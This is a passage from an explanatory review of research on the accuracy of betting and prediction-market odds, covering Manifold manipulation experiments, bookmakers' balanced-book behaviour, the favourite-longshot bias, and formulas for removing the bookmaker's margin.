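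Traders also had very little to gain from correcting these prices. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market that would have cost more than 200 Mana to move by 5 percentage points, and 100 Mana was worth $1 in charitable donations. Under a standard version of Manifold's pricing formula, a trader who knew that the correct probability was 50% and fully reversed a 200-Mana trade would have gained about 10 Mana on average, or ten cents for charity.

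The effect persisted when real money was at stake. In a follow-up on 110 Manifold markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap began at 8 points and shrank substantially over six days, but remained on each day they measured. Among markets with some trading in the previous 24 hours, traders reversed 43% of the shock, compared with 51% in similar play-money markets. The follow-up was too small to show whether real money speeds up the correction.

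These errors would be hard to find in an archive, because a random shift of 5 percentage points in either direction raises the expected Brier score by only 0.0025 (0.05²) and does not make prices too high or too low on average.

Richer manipulators might have larger effects. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated an election market with a wealthy, biased trader. The trader moved the price roughly in proportion to their share of all the money in the market, and the distortion lasted longer when other traders followed the price or learned slowly. The distortion was temporary, but the simulated traders kept receiving new evidence about the true state of the election, and real traders may not have such evidence.

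### Lucky winners on Polymarket

If money brings information into a market, larger markets should be more accurate. Comparing large markets with small ones is a poor test, because the events that attract the most money may also be easier or harder to predict. In *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (October 2026), the economics blogger Nicholas Decker avoids this problem by using bettors' luck. He follows individual Polymarket accounts from one market to another. People who win a bet spend much of the money on other markets, and they favour the kinds they already use.

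Suppose two people bet on opposite sides of the 2024 presidential election when the price is 50 cents. One also bets on New York's weather and the other on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. Given the odds, who wins the election bet is a matter of luck. More money then flows into the winner's other market, weather or basketball, for reasons unrelated to how predictable either subject is.

Economists call this a shift-share design. In simplified form, the unexpected money reaching market j is

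Σᵢ sᵢⱼ (Wᵢ − E[Wᵢ])

where sᵢⱼ is the share of trader i's bets that goes to market j, Wᵢ is what the trader's earlier bets paid, and E[Wᵢ] is what they would pay on average. Suppose the weather bettor's election contracts pay $10,000 or nothing with equal probability, and 30% of this person's bets are on the weather. The unexpected money is then $1,500 after a win and −$1,500 after a loss. Decker calculates the average by redrawing the results of the earlier markets many times. Subtracting it matters because some markets attract heavy bettors and would receive more winnings even in an average year, and those markets may differ in other ways.

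Decker finds that extra money does not affect accuracy in the short run because it does not affect prices. It would have been worrying if lucky winners had moved prices, since nobody learns about the weather by winning an election bet. The stable prices suggest that other traders were willing to take the opposite side without demanding a noticeably better price.

Market size may still matter despite this result. Decker points out that people may invest in better algorithms and forecasts when they expect a market to be large. A windfall arrives after they have decided whether to invest, so the study cannot detect this effect. A permanent increase in the money available could also attract people who do not currently bet.

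The windfalls also go to markets that other people are already trading. Adding a little more money may not affect their accuracy, even if the first few thousand dollars affected it a great deal. Decker hoped to estimate how accurate a market would be with no money in it, but the effect of small additions can't show that unless every dollar has the same effect.

### What carries over to professional bookmakers

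No bookmaker set prices for profit in any of these experiments, so they provide no direct evidence of what bookmakers believe, and we can learn more from them about the customers. For *Intuition speed as a predictor of choice and confidence*, Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2019) recruited 330 people online for a flat payment of $1 and asked them to predict basketball games between unnamed teams. A quarter failed a two-question test on how point spreads work and could not continue. The other 248 chose the favourite against the spread 64.4% of the time, and the majority backed the favourite in 34 of the 44 games. Favourites beat the spread in 26 of those games, but participants were no more likely to choose the favourite in the games where it beat the spread.

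Loyalty and greed cannot explain this preference, because there were no team names and nothing was at stake. Simmons and colleagues also found a preference for favourites among enthusiastic fans betting real money, so modest stakes do not remove it. Professional odds compilers may not share it. To set a spread, they estimate the margin of victory, which the fans did without bias. Compilers also have statistical models, and their errors can lose their employer a lot of money.

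Manifold's use of play money is a less serious limitation than the small sums involved. When Manifold gave a week's notice that it would cut the charitable value of Mana to a tenth, the number of donations to its most popular charity fund rose more than a hundredfold that week, so its users clearly cared what their winnings were worth. A 5-percentage-point error in the price that offered about ten cents on Manifold would be worth £500 per bet to someone with a £10,000 limit at ordinary point-spread odds. A sharp bookmaker would move its price after a few such bets from a customer with a good record. It would also have little reason to move its price after a random bet from someone with no record.

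Rasooly and Rozzi's results are therefore a poor guide to how long an error would last in the closing odds on a Premier League match. They are more useful for a retail bookmaker's odds on the next leader of a minor party, because low betting limits there leave an informed customer little to gain from the same error.

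## Bookmakers' own records and statements

Bookmakers rarely reveal how much money they take on each side of an event, so most researchers have had to work from odds and results alone. Other sources include account books seized by prosecutors, entries to a betting contest, and figures that one large American firm now publishes. Researchers can use these to check the most common explanation of how bookmakers set their odds.

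### The balanced-book hypothesis

Many people believe that a bookmaker adjusts its odds to attract the right amount of money on each side, so that it earns the same whatever happens. In the lecture slides *The Book Balancing Myth*, Whelan (2026) quotes this account from Wikipedia, Google's AI summaries and academic papers going back to 1967. For example, the economists Linda and Bill Woodland wrote in 1994 that the bookie "has no desire to participate as an active gambler".

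Whelan illustrates the idea with a tennis match on which customers have staked €800 on Aryna Sabalenka and €200 on Emma Raducanu. If the bookmaker wants to pay out €950 whoever wins, it offers odds of 1.1875 on Sabalenka and 4.75 on Raducanu and keeps €50. The normalised probabilities, 80% and 20%, are the two players' shares of the money, as in a betting pool, so the bookmaker can set these odds without an opinion about who will win.

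If bookmakers set odds to balance their books, the odds would reflect what customers wanted to bet on rather than what the bookmakers believed, and would be only as accurate as the customers' betting. A firm's records should also show that the money on each match was split in roughly the proportions that balance the book, that profits were steady, and that the odds moved when customers bet heavily on one side.

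### Six illegal bookmakers in New York

In *Illegal Sports Bookmakers*, Strumpf (2003) studied six illegal bookmakers who operated in and around New York between 1995 and 2000. Most of the records came from arrests by the Brooklyn district attorney's office. For three of the businesses, Strumpf could compare individual bets with the legal odds in Las Vegas and simulate the possible profits and losses.

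| | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 280 | 112 | 54 |
| Average daily stakes | $521,000 | $68,000 | $19,000 |
| Typical weekly swing in revenue (standard deviation) | $240,000 | $28,400 | $5,300 |
| Hedging bets with other bookmakers | None | One in a week | About every other day |
| Variation in odds explained by Las Vegas odds | 91% | 95% | 99.9% |

None of the three bookmakers balanced its book. Strumpf calculated what the large bookmaker would win or lose on a typical day's bets under every combination of results. The outcomes ranged from a loss of $210,000 to a gain of $250,000. This bookmaker could have reduced the risk by placing bets elsewhere, but never did. It also hardly adjusted its odds. When it stood to lose $25,000 if a team won, it raised that team's inverse odds by only about 0.4 percentage points.

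Strumpf estimates that the large bookmaker earned about $0.9 million in an average year but had a one-in-three chance of losing money in any given year. He concludes that its owners can't have minded risk much. Another possible explanation he mentions is that they thought they could predict games better than their customers.

Although the Brooklyn bookmakers took risks, they mostly copied Las Vegas odds, which they got from a subscription service. Strumpf attributes this to the fact that customers could bet on either team. A bookmaker who offered worse odds on one team than Las Vegas did would usually be offering better odds on the other, and customers with access to both markets could exploit the difference. The Brooklyn odds therefore revealed little about what anyone in Brooklyn believed.

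The main exceptions involved local fans. The small bookmaker moved its point spreads by roughly one point against New York teams for all its customers. The large one charged different customers different prices. About a quarter of its customers backed baseball's New York Yankees in at least 90% of their bets on Yankees games. Strumpf estimates that these customers were willing to pay an extra 4.2 cents per dollar staked, almost twice the usual commission on baseball. On a recording from another bookmaker, a clerk laughs about a customer who regularly backs basketball's New York Knicks, asking "Don't he realize the boss is charging him four points extra?" The clerk adds that a better-informed customer always gets the Las Vegas line.

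When a bookmaker offers two people different odds on the same team at the same moment, at most one of those odds can equal the bookmaker's estimate plus a standard margin. But this practice affected few bets. Strumpf calculates that it added about 0.3 cents per dollar staked to the large bookmaker's revenue, compared with a normal commission of two to three cents.

The records come from bookmakers who were caught, and they may have been more reckless than others. Strumpf replies that former bookmakers who were never arrested describe similar methods. The records also cover only 22 days of betting for the large business and one week for the medium one.

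### Legal bookmakers today

Legal bookmakers also say that they don't balance their books. Jay Kornegay, who ran a large sportsbook in Las Vegas for many years, called the idea "a little urban legend" and said that probably none of the games on a given day had balanced betting. Whelan writes in *The Balanced Book Myth* that his co-author Tadgh Hegarty, an experienced bookmaker, gave him the same answer and said that the goal was the highest average profit over all bets.

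DraftKings, the second-largest American sportsbook, now publishes the percentage of money on each side of its markets. Whelan found that very few of these splits were close to even. A balanced book can also have an uneven split, since it would have 80% of the money on an 80% favourite. But after combining the splits with the odds, he concluded that DraftKings was taking a position on almost every bet.

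DraftKings' profits also vary too much for a firm that avoids risk. According to the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *DraftKings Cat. 3 Sports Wagering Revenue Report May 2026* (2026), the company kept between 6.3% and 14.0% of settled stakes each month from March 2023 to May 2026. Some of this variation could come from changes in what people bet on, because bookmakers earn more on combination bets than on single games. The season cannot explain all of it, because DraftKings kept 11.2% in September 2024 but only 6.6% in September 2025, and both months included the start of the football season. The company made money in all 39 months, so the risks on individual games largely cancelled out.

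### Levitt's football contest

Bookmakers who don't balance their books may be posting their honest estimates, or they may be shading the odds to exploit their customers. Levitt (2004) argued in *Why are gambling markets organised so differently from financial markets?* that they shade the odds. The details below come from the working-paper version, *How Do Markets Function?* (Levitt, 2002).

An online sportsbook ran a contest during the 2001–02 National Football League season. Each of the 285 entrants paid $250 and was supposed to pick five games a week against the point spread for 17 weeks. The sportsbook paid out all the entry fees as prizes, including $42,750 for the person who made the most correct picks. Levitt obtained all 19,770 picks, covering 242 games.

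In the median game, almost two thirds of the picks were on the same team. The more popular team attracted between 50% and 55% of the picks in only a fifth of the games. Random picking would have produced such an even split in nearly two thirds of them. A bookmaker trying to balance the betting could have predicted much of the imbalance, because entrants preferred favourites, especially favourites playing away from home.

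Levitt then checked how often these popular teams covered, meaning that they beat the spread, over 21 seasons.

| Type of team | Share of contest picks in its games | How often it covered, 1980–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourites playing at home | 56.1% | 48.8% |
| Favourites playing away | 68.2% | 46.7% |
| All favourites | 60.6% | 48.2% |

The most popular type of team covered the spread least often, as we would expect if bookmakers set spreads slightly too high for favourites because people would back them anyway.

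To see how this raises profits, let p be the favourite's chance of covering and f its share of the money. Let v be the commission, which losing bettors pay on top of each dollar they hoped to win. It is 0.10 at the usual point-spread odds. If the split of the money is unrelated to the result, the average share of the money on the losing side is

(1 − p)f + p(1 − f) = f + p − 2pf

The bookmaker collects 1 + v on each unit of losing bets and pays out 1 on each unit of winning bets, so its expected profit is

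(2 + v)(f + p − 2pf) − 1

With a fair spread, the favourite covers half the time and the bookmaker's profit is 5.0%, however the bets are split. If the favourite covers 48% of the time but attracts 60% of the money, the profit is 5.8%. These percentages are per dollar that bettors stand to win, and as shares of the money staked they are 4.5% and 5.3%.

Levitt estimated that shading raised bookmakers' gross profits by 20% to 30%, with a central figure of 23%. He combined the contest picks with the cover rates from the 21 seasons and calculated that bettors should win 49.45% of their bets, which gives the bookmaker a gross profit of 6.2%. Always betting against away favourites breaks even if those favourites cover 47.6% of the time. They covered slightly less often than that, though the difference was within the margin of error.

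Even if Levitt is right, the spread remains close to the bookmaker's estimate. Results of professional football games differ from the spread with a standard deviation of roughly 14 points, so a bookmaker can lower the favourite's chance of covering from 50% to 48% by moving the spread only about two thirds of a point.

The evidence has several weaknesses. Entrants made picks without staking money on individual games, so every pick counted equally. Levitt acknowledges that his conclusions could be wrong if large bettors outside the contest took the other side. The prizes also gave entrants a reason to make unpopular picks, since an entrant who agreed with everyone else was unlikely to finish first. Only 100 of the 285 entrants made picks every week.

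Levitt also did not observe how bookmakers chose the spreads. A bookmaker would have produced the same cover rates if it had overrated favourites by mistake, or if it had moved its spreads partway toward balancing the money. Such a mistake is hard to believe over 21 seasons, because bookmakers could have noticed it in their own results, but partial balancing is harder to rule out.

Levitt also found no sign that some entrants were better than others, and concluded that the bookmakers were at least as good at predicting games as the best bettors in the contest. But the test was not very sensitive, because over 85 picks luck alone moves a person's success rate by about five percentage points in either direction, enough to hide the skill of a bettor who wins 55% of the time.

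### Profit and money on the losing side

Levitt's formula assumes that the betting contains no information about who will cover. Dmochowski (2026), in *The Profit—Bias Identity in Sports Betting*, drops that assumption. Suppose both sides of a bet have decimal odds D, and let Q be the average share of the money on the losing side. The bookmaker takes in all the stakes and pays D for each unit on the winning side, so its expected profit per unit staked is

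1 − D(1 − Q)

This is just bookkeeping, and it holds whatever bettors know. Dmochowski then separates the profit into parts. Let s be the shading, measured as 50% minus the favourite's chance of covering. Let l be the public's lean, which is the favourite's share of the money minus 50%. Let c be the covariance between the favourite's share of the money and its failure to cover, which is positive when people back favourites most heavily in the games where they fail. Then

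expected profit = hold + 2D(s × l + c)

Shading and a public lean earn the bookmaker extra only when they occur together. Levitt's formula is the case in which c is zero. The table shows the results at the usual odds of 1.909 when favourites attract 60% of the money on average.

| | Bookmaker's expected profit per unit staked |
|---|---|
| Fair spread, betting unrelated to results | 4.5% |
| Favourite covers 48% of the time, betting unrelated to results | 5.3% |
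| Fair spread, but favourites attract 61% of the money when they cover and 59% when they don't | 2.6% |

A small amount of information among bettors can therefore cost the bookmaker more than shading earns. In Levitt's contest, for example, entrants won 50.1% of their picks rather than the 49.45% he had calculated. At that rate, a bookmaker taking equal bets on every pick would have made about 4.8%, slightly less than the 5.0% from a balanced book. The contest covered only one season, so the difference may well be luck, but the 23% gain is a projection that a bookmaker would not have achieved on the contest picks.

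Dmochowski applied the method to DraftKings' published splits for 1,139 baseball games played between 31 May and 28 August 2026. The bets were on the run line, a handicap that is nearly always 1.5 runs, so the two sides had different odds. Dmochowski therefore measured the lean by comparing each side's share of the money with its normalised probability.

The public bet heavily on favourites, whose share of the money exceeded their normalised probability by about 30 percentage points at home and 25 away. Yet DraftKings' estimated profit was 5.2% of stakes (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 9.4%), statistically indistinguishable from its hold of 4.4%. A direct comparison of the odds with the results also showed no detectable shading.

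Customers looked unusually bad at picking winners, mostly because the data combined games with a home favourite and games with an away favourite. Across all games, home teams attracted 56.4% of the money when bets on them lost and 50.6% when bets on them won. The gap almost disappeared when Dmochowski looked at the two kinds of game separately. Favourites attract more money, and run-line bets on them also lose more often because they have to win by at least two runs.

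The hourly data test the balanced-book hypothesis more directly. When the home team's share of the money rose by one percentage point, the team's normalised probability moved by no more than about 0.01 points over the next 12 hours, which is indistinguishable from zero. DraftKings may still have responded to particular customers whose bets were too small to affect the split of the money.

### Could both studies be right?

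The baseball results may not contradict Levitt. Dmochowski calculates that each percentage point of shading toward the popular side would have raised DraftKings' profit by 1.35% of stakes. Shading of two points, about what Levitt found in football, would have raised the expected profit from 4.4% to 7.1%, well inside the confidence interval. The data rule out only shading above 3.7 points.

Results of individual games vary so much that a study of this size would detect two points of shading only about 23% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 5,900 games, almost two and a half baseball seasons. A bookmaker also has little reason to shade by amounts large enough for the study to rule out, because with a hold of 4.4%, shading beyond about two or three points would let informed customers profit by backing the other side.

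The two bookmakers may also have behaved differently. Bettors had fewer firms to choose from in American football in 2001 than in baseball in 2026, and competition makes shading more expensive. But the large lean in the baseball data should have given DraftKings an especially strong incentive to shade. Shading by two points would have increased its profit by around 60%, compared with 17% in the football example. If DraftKings really didn't shade its odds, something must have stopped it, such as the risk of losing money to informed bettors.

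The data also differ. Levitt counted picks, while DraftKings reports shares of money, so a few large bets on underdogs would affect only DraftKings' figures. Dmochowski did not know how much was bet on each game and had to treat the amounts as equal.

Other evidence suggests that bookmakers sometimes don't take advantage of customers' strong preference for one side of a bet. Whelan's slides describe a 2016 study in which Flepp, Nüesch and Franck used a German bookmaker's records of bets on whether football matches would have more than 2.5 goals. About 80% of the money was on "over", perhaps because few people enjoy hoping for a low-scoring match, so the bookmaker was not balancing its book. Yet "over" and "under" bets had the same average return, which means the bookmaker was not charging extra for the more popular bet.

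Whelan doubts that shading matters much, and argues that DraftKings would not publish its betting splits if they could help customers beat it. That is probably true, but bookmakers could still shade their odds slightly without giving customers enough of an edge to overcome the margin.

### The Brexit referendum

On 23 June 2016, the day Britain voted on whether to remain in the European Union, IBTimes UK's *EU referendum* reported the odds at two large bookmakers.

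| | Remain | Leave | Normalised probability of Remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladbrokes | 1/7 (decimal 1.14) | 9/2 (5.50) | 83% |
| William Hill | 2/9 (1.22) | 3/1 (4.00) | 77% |

The firms differed by six percentage points. If both prices were available at once, someone who backed Remain at William Hill and Leave at Ladbrokes faced a booksum of exactly 1, so the prices could not have differed much more without offering bettors a sure profit. When voting ended, the odds implied that Remain was about 90% likely to win, but Leave won with 52% of the vote.

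After the referendum, the press emphasised the difference between the number of bets and the amount staked. According to The Independent's *EU Referendum* (2016), three quarters of the £40 million staked was on Remain, but far more individual bets were on Leave. Matthew Shaddick, the head of political betting at Ladbrokes, explained that only the money mattered to the odds, so one bet of £10,000 counted as much as 10,000 bets of £1. He suggested that wealthy people's support for Remain might have biased the market, and that there might have been too few dispassionate investors to correct it.

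That may be right, but the split would look similar without any such bias. Shortly before the vote, Ladbrokes offered 1/4 on Remain and 4/1 on Leave. At those odds, winning £100 required a stake of £400 on Remain but only £25 on Leave. If equal numbers of people placed each bet, 94% of the money would be on Remain. The number of bets is no better as a forecast, because a £2 bet made for fun counts as much as a large one made after careful research.

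In the same statement, published in City AM's *Ladbrokes says betting markets will face “tough questions”*, Shaddick said bookmakers do not offer political markets to help people forecast: "We do it to turn a profit (or at least not lose too much)." He added that the vote had worked out very well for Ladbrokes and that nobody at its headquarters would be criticising the odds. A bookmaker can therefore profit from odds that turn out to be misleading if its customers are wrong in the same direction.

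Leave's win is weak evidence about whether the odds were accurate, as any single result would be, and it could have disproved only a forecast of 0%. Ladbrokes' odds on the morning of the vote gave Leave a 17% chance. If Leave's chance was really 40%, its win was about 2.4 times as likely as the odds implied. Someone who had thought the two figures equally plausible should now be about 70% confident in the 40% figure. Someone who had been 90% confident in the 17% figure, and had otherwise believed the 40% one, should still be about 80% confident in it.

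Shaddick similarly noted that nobody could rerun the vote and that large political betting markets were too new to have much of a record. He also recalled that before the 2015 general election, the odds had given the Conservatives an 80% chance of being the largest party while polls showed a dead heat. Neither that success nor the failure in 2016 is much evidence of how accurate the odds are. It would take around 190 independent votes to tell reliably whether outcomes priced at 17% were happening 25% of the time.

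Before the vote, Shaddick told The Independent that he thought the betting markets were overconfident about Remain, and he warned people not to take the market's odds as the chance of a Remain win. His own firm, Ladbrokes, was still taking bets at similar odds, with Remain the clear favourite. He gave no probability of his own, so we don't know how far his estimate was from the market's.

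## Sports odds compared with results

Professional sport produces thousands of results a year, enough for researchers to check whether outcomes with a normalised probability of 20% happen about 20% of the time. Joseph Buchdahl, a writer on gambling, keeps two public archives that match results with bookmakers' odds, one for football and one for tennis.

### How to test odds with an archive

Researchers usually convert every price into a normalised probability, sort the bets from least to most likely, and divide them into groups. They then calculate each group's win rate, which is the share of bets that won, and its loss rate, which is what a bettor would have lost per unit staked by putting the same amount on every bet. The win rate should be close to the group's average probability. If bookmakers charge the same margin on every outcome, the loss rate should be about the same in every group.

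For longshots, a small error in the probability makes a large difference to bettors' loss rate. If bettors place 1,000 one-unit bets at decimal odds of 12, each with a normalised probability of 7.8%, and 78 win, they get back 936 units and lose 6.4%. If only 62 win, the win rate is 1.6 percentage points below the normalised probability, but the loss is 25.6%.

Long odds also increase the effect of luck. If the true chance is 6.2%, the loss on 1,000 such bets could easily be anything from about 8% to 44%. For 1,000 bets on a strong favourite at 1.22, the range is only about three points either side of the average. Very little can therefore be learned about longshots from a few hundred matches. In *Why do some soccer bettors lose more money than others?*, Buhagiar, Cortis and Newall (2018) used 163,992 odds from 41,003 matches and divided them into 20 groups of at least 4,100 bets each.

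They also calculated a Brier score for each group, which was 0.081 for outcomes with a probability below 15% and about 0.25 for those near 50%. They concluded that bookmakers predict longshots better than favourites. But a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would show the same pattern, because the part of the score that no forecaster can remove, p(1 − p), is 0.09 at 10% and 0.25 at 50%.

### Horse racing

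In *Odds Adjustments by American Horse-Race Bettors* (1949), Griffith treated pool odds as a "psychological probability" and compared them with results. Researchers have since repeated the comparison around the world. According to Whelan, losses typically increase slowly as the odds lengthen, then very steeply. *Parallax and Tax* (2019) found that in American races, favourites at even money (decimal odds of 2) return 85 cents per dollar staked on average, which means they win about 42.5% of the time. Horses at 30/1 return far less.

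Economists have long disagreed about why bets on longshots give a poor return. Bettors may misjudge longshots' chances, or they may judge them correctly and accept the poor return because they enjoy a small chance of a large win. In the second case, the odds would be a biased forecast even though nobody's beliefs were biased. Odds on single horses cannot settle the question, because either explanation can be made to fit them.

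*Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) uses compound bets to test whether the bias comes from a love of long odds or from misjudged probabilities. One such bet is the exacta, which pays only if the bettor names the first two horses in the correct order. Suppose that horses with a 10% chance of winning attract 12% of the money, and horses with a 1% chance attract 2%. Now consider an exacta on a horse with a 10% chance of winning and another with a 10% chance of coming second if the first one wins. The bet has a 1% chance of success. Bettors who love long odds should treat it like any other 1% chance and price it at about 2%. Bettors who misjudge each 10% chance as 12% should price it at 12% of 12%, or 1.4%.

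Snowberg and Wolfers found, using a large set of American races, that misjudged probabilities explained the prices of compound bets better than love of risk did. Their test relies on an assumption about how people think, because a bettor who misjudged the 1% chance as a whole would also price the exacta at 2%. Vaughan Williams, Sung and colleagues (2016) also favoured misjudgement over love of risk, after finding the bias in online poker.

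Racetracks may contribute to these misjudgements. Before betting begins, American tracks print "morning-line" odds in the race card, which do not formally affect what a bet pays. *The Favorite Longshot Midas* (2018) found that horses with morning-line odds of 1/1 won nearly two races in three, rather than the half that the odds suggest, while longshots won less often than their odds suggested. Tracks rarely print odds shorter than 1/1, so strong favourites are grouped with moderate ones, which may partly explain the result for favourites. *Parallax and Tax* suggests a more cynical explanation. In its model, a broker that profits from misleading bettors will exaggerate the chances of longshots and understate those of favourites, provided that large deceptions are disproportionately costly.

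The bias also appears in the odds of British bookmakers. *The Favourite-Longshot Bias Across Different Classes of Horse Races* (Shing, 2005) examines the 2003 flat-racing season. Shing found that the nature of the bias had not changed, although betting exchanges had opened and bettors had far more information than before.

### Football and tennis

Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Forecasting Soccer Matches With Betting Odds*, studied 84,230 matches from 22 European leagues between 2011 and 2022. They used the average closing odds across many bookmakers rather than the best odds, because the latter were often promotions with low betting limits. In a companion paper, *Calculating The Bookmaker's Margin* (2023), they compared the football results with those for professional tennis.

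| | Football | Tennis |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | 84,230 | 58,112 |
| Loss on the least likely tenth of bets | 17% | 23% |
| Loss on the most likely tenth of bets | 2% | 3% |
| Average loss on all bets | 7.8% | 7.5% |
| Average loss predicted from the booksum | 6.5% | 5.4% |

Differences between leagues or seasons do not explain the football pattern. After allowing for both, Hegarty and Whelan found that the tenth of bets most likely to win returned 13 cents more per dollar than the tenth least likely to win. In *Efficiencies and Favourite-Longshot Bias*, Whelan (2026) found the same pattern in a larger set of 453,765 football bets and 262,638 tennis bets.

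The errors are small in percentage points. The least likely tenth of football bets had an average normalised probability of 14%, and a 17% loss implies that about 12.4% of them won. The most likely tenth had an average of 63%, and about 66% of them won. A journalist who quoted the normalised probabilities would seldom mislead readers by much, but people who bet on longshots lost money about eight times as fast as people who bet on favourites. Such small errors are easy to miss in smaller samples, which may be why Elaad and colleagues found no significant bias in eight years of English football.

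In Buhagiar and colleagues' narrower groups, losses rise fast at the bottom of the range. Their figures cover bets on the result and on whether a match will have more than 2.5 goals.

| Normalised probability | Number of bets | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 9,126 | 26.2% |
| 15% to 20% | 8,726 | 13.8% |
| 20% to 25% | 13,125 | 11.4% |
| 30% to 32.5% | 8,629 | 9.4% |
| 40% to 42.5% | 7,855 | 8.2% |
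| 50% to 52.5% | 7,016 | 3.7% |
| 65% and above | 6,919 | 2.0% |

In the lowest group, bets on away teams lost 29%, while bets on home teams lost 11%. Only 1,477 bets were on home teams, so some of the gap may be luck. Hegarty and Whelan found no significant difference between home and away bets when they compared bets with similar probabilities, but they found that bets on draws returned about 2.5 cents more per dollar than other bets.

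### Where the bias is absent or reversed

Asian handicap betting is the best-studied exception. If the handicap is one goal, a bet on the stronger team wins if the team wins by two or more, and the bookmaker refunds all stakes if it wins by exactly one. The bookmaker therefore quotes odds on only two of the three outcomes, so normalising alone cannot produce the probabilities. Hegarty and Whelan assumed that the chance of a refund equals its historical frequency, which is 28.3% for whole-goal handicaps, and divided the remaining 71.7% between the two teams in proportion to their inverse odds. At odds of 1.90 on the stronger team and 1.96 on the weaker one, the bets have a 36.4% and a 35.3% chance of winning, respectively.

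These probabilities were very accurate. For example, for handicaps ending in a quarter of a goal, the method predicted that 42.3% of bets on the stronger team would win in full, and 42.2% did. The average loss was 3.6%, exactly as the odds implied. Bets with about a 26% chance of a full win lost 3.5%, and those with about a 48% chance lost 4.1%. In ordinary betting on the same matches, the losses at those probabilities were 9.4% and 6.1%.

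This comparison is less direct than it appears because the handicap market offers hardly any real longshots. Four fifths of the handicap odds in the sample were between 1.77 and 2.08. Bets with only a 26% chance of winning in full usually also had a good chance of a refund or a partial win. The results show that bookmakers price these fairly even contests accurately, but they are weak evidence of how the same firms would price a team with a 7% chance. Hegarty and Whelan's *Returns on Complex Bets* (2024) found that value also varied within the handicap market, with bets that had no possibility of a refund offering the worst value and bets with a possible full refund the best.

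The handicap market also adjusted well to an almost unprecedented change. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, playing at home was worth about a quarter of a goal. When matches resumed without spectators, bookmakers' handicaps implied that this advantage had halved. Whelan reports that early results seemed inconsistent with this, but once enough matches had been played, the average matched the bookmakers' figure almost perfectly.

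Some exceptions in American sports involve ordinary bets on who will win. Whelan found the usual bias at American bookmakers in ice hockey and American football, but none in basketball's NBA or in Major League Baseball. He suggests that bookmakers compete harder on price in these two sports because games almost every night keep customers coming back. His explanation fits the theory that market power causes the bias, though he did not test it separately. Forrest and McHale (2007), in *Anyone for Tennis (Betting)?*, mention other American markets where the bias is zero or negative. Buhagiar and colleagues list studies that found larger losses on favourites in baseball, at Asian racecourses and occasionally in football. A correction that works for one sport could therefore make the probabilities less accurate in another.

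### Ways to remove the margin

Several formulas are meant to correct the errors that normalising causes when the margin is larger on longshots. To compare them, we use a match with decimal odds of 1.22 on the home team, 6.00 on the draw and 12.00 on the away team. The inverse odds are 82.0%, 16.7% and 8.3%, and the booksum is 1.070. We write x for an outcome's inverse odds, B for the booksum and p for the probability we want to estimate.

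**Normalising** sets p = x/B. It assumes that every bet on the match has the same expected loss, here 6.5%.

**Shin's formula** assumes that the bookmaker shortens the odds to cover its losses to insiders, who stake a fraction z of the money, and that it otherwise breaks even. Under those assumptions, the model described earlier gives

x²/B = zp + (1 − z)p²

To use it, we guess a value of z, solve this quadratic equation for each outcome's p, and add up the results. If the total is more than 1, we try a larger z, and if it is less, a smaller one. In the example, the total is 1 when z is about 3.7%.

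The assumption of zero profit is false. Whelan points out that the bookmaker Flutter kept 10.7% of stakes at its British and Irish sportsbook in 2022 and 11.8% in 2023. He also found that the estimates of z had a correlation of 0.99 with the booksum in football and 0.97 in tennis, so z really measures the margin. The formula can still improve the probabilities, as it did in the earlier example without insiders, because it takes proportionally more off longshots.

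**The power method** raises all the inverse odds to the same power k, chosen so that the results add up to 1:

p = xᵏ

In this match, k is about 1.114. The expected return on a bet is then D^−(k − 1), where D is the decimal odds, so each doubling of the odds lowers the return by about 7.6%.

**Regression on past results** replaces these assumptions with data. Goto and colleagues propose a simple version:

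pᵢ = xᵢ^β / Σ xⱼ^β

The researcher finds the value of β that gives the best log score on a set of past matches, then applies it to new ones. If β is 1, the formula is the same as normalising, and a higher β means a stronger favourite-longshot bias. More complex regressions fit separate parameters for home wins, draws and away wins. All of them assume that the bookmaker will spread its margin as it did in the past.

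**The equal-confidence method**, also from Goto and colleagues, treats the inverse odds as estimates with some statistical error and lowers each of them by the same number of standard errors. They assume that the number of bets on an outcome is proportional to x, which makes the standard error proportional to √(1 − x). The formula is

p = x − c√(1 − x)

with c chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The margin is then spread fairly evenly in percentage points, with slightly more taken from longshots. For very long odds the result can be negative, in which case the method reverts to normalising, but this happened in fewer than one match in a thousand.

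| Method | Home win | Draw | Away win | Implied loss on an away bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalising | 76.6% | 15.6% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Shin's formula | 78.9% | 14.6% | 6.5% | 21.8% |
| Power method | 80.1% | 13.6% | 6.3% | 24.7% |
| Regression with β = 1.12 | 80.3% | 13.5% | 6.2% | 25.5% |
| Equal-confidence method | 80.7% | 13.9% | 5.4% | 34.9% |

The same longshot has a 7.8% chance under one method and a 5.4% chance under another. Buhagiar and colleagues reported that bets on away teams with a normalised probability below 15% lost 29% on average, which suggests that normalising is badly wrong about bets like this one. We can't tell from that result which of the other methods is best, because the group mixes longer and shorter odds.

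### Does the choice of method matter?

Goto and colleagues compared the methods on 90,014 football matches from 2012 to 2024, using odds from five bookmakers. The table gives average log scores, for which lower is better, and the β they fitted for each bookmaker.

| Bookmaker | Normalising | Shin | Power | Equal-confidence | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet365 | 1.00372 | 1.00336 | 1.00334 | 1.00341 | 1.08 |
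| Bet&Win | 1.00417 | 1.00356 | 1.00350 | 1.00349 | 1.12 |
| Interwetten | 1.00575 | 1.00477 | 1.00455 | 1.00449 | 1.15 |
| Pinnacle | 1.00449 | 1.00432 | 1.00431 | 1.00428 | 1.06 |
| William Hill | 1.00425 | 1.00360 | 1.00349 | 1.00359 | 1.12 |

Normalising performed worst at all five bookmakers. Goto and colleagues report that their equal-confidence method did significantly better than every other method at most of them. The power method beat it at Bet365 and William Hill, and Shin's formula also beat it at Bet365. The fitted β was above 1 at every bookmaker and lowest at Pinnacle, the sharp bookmaker.

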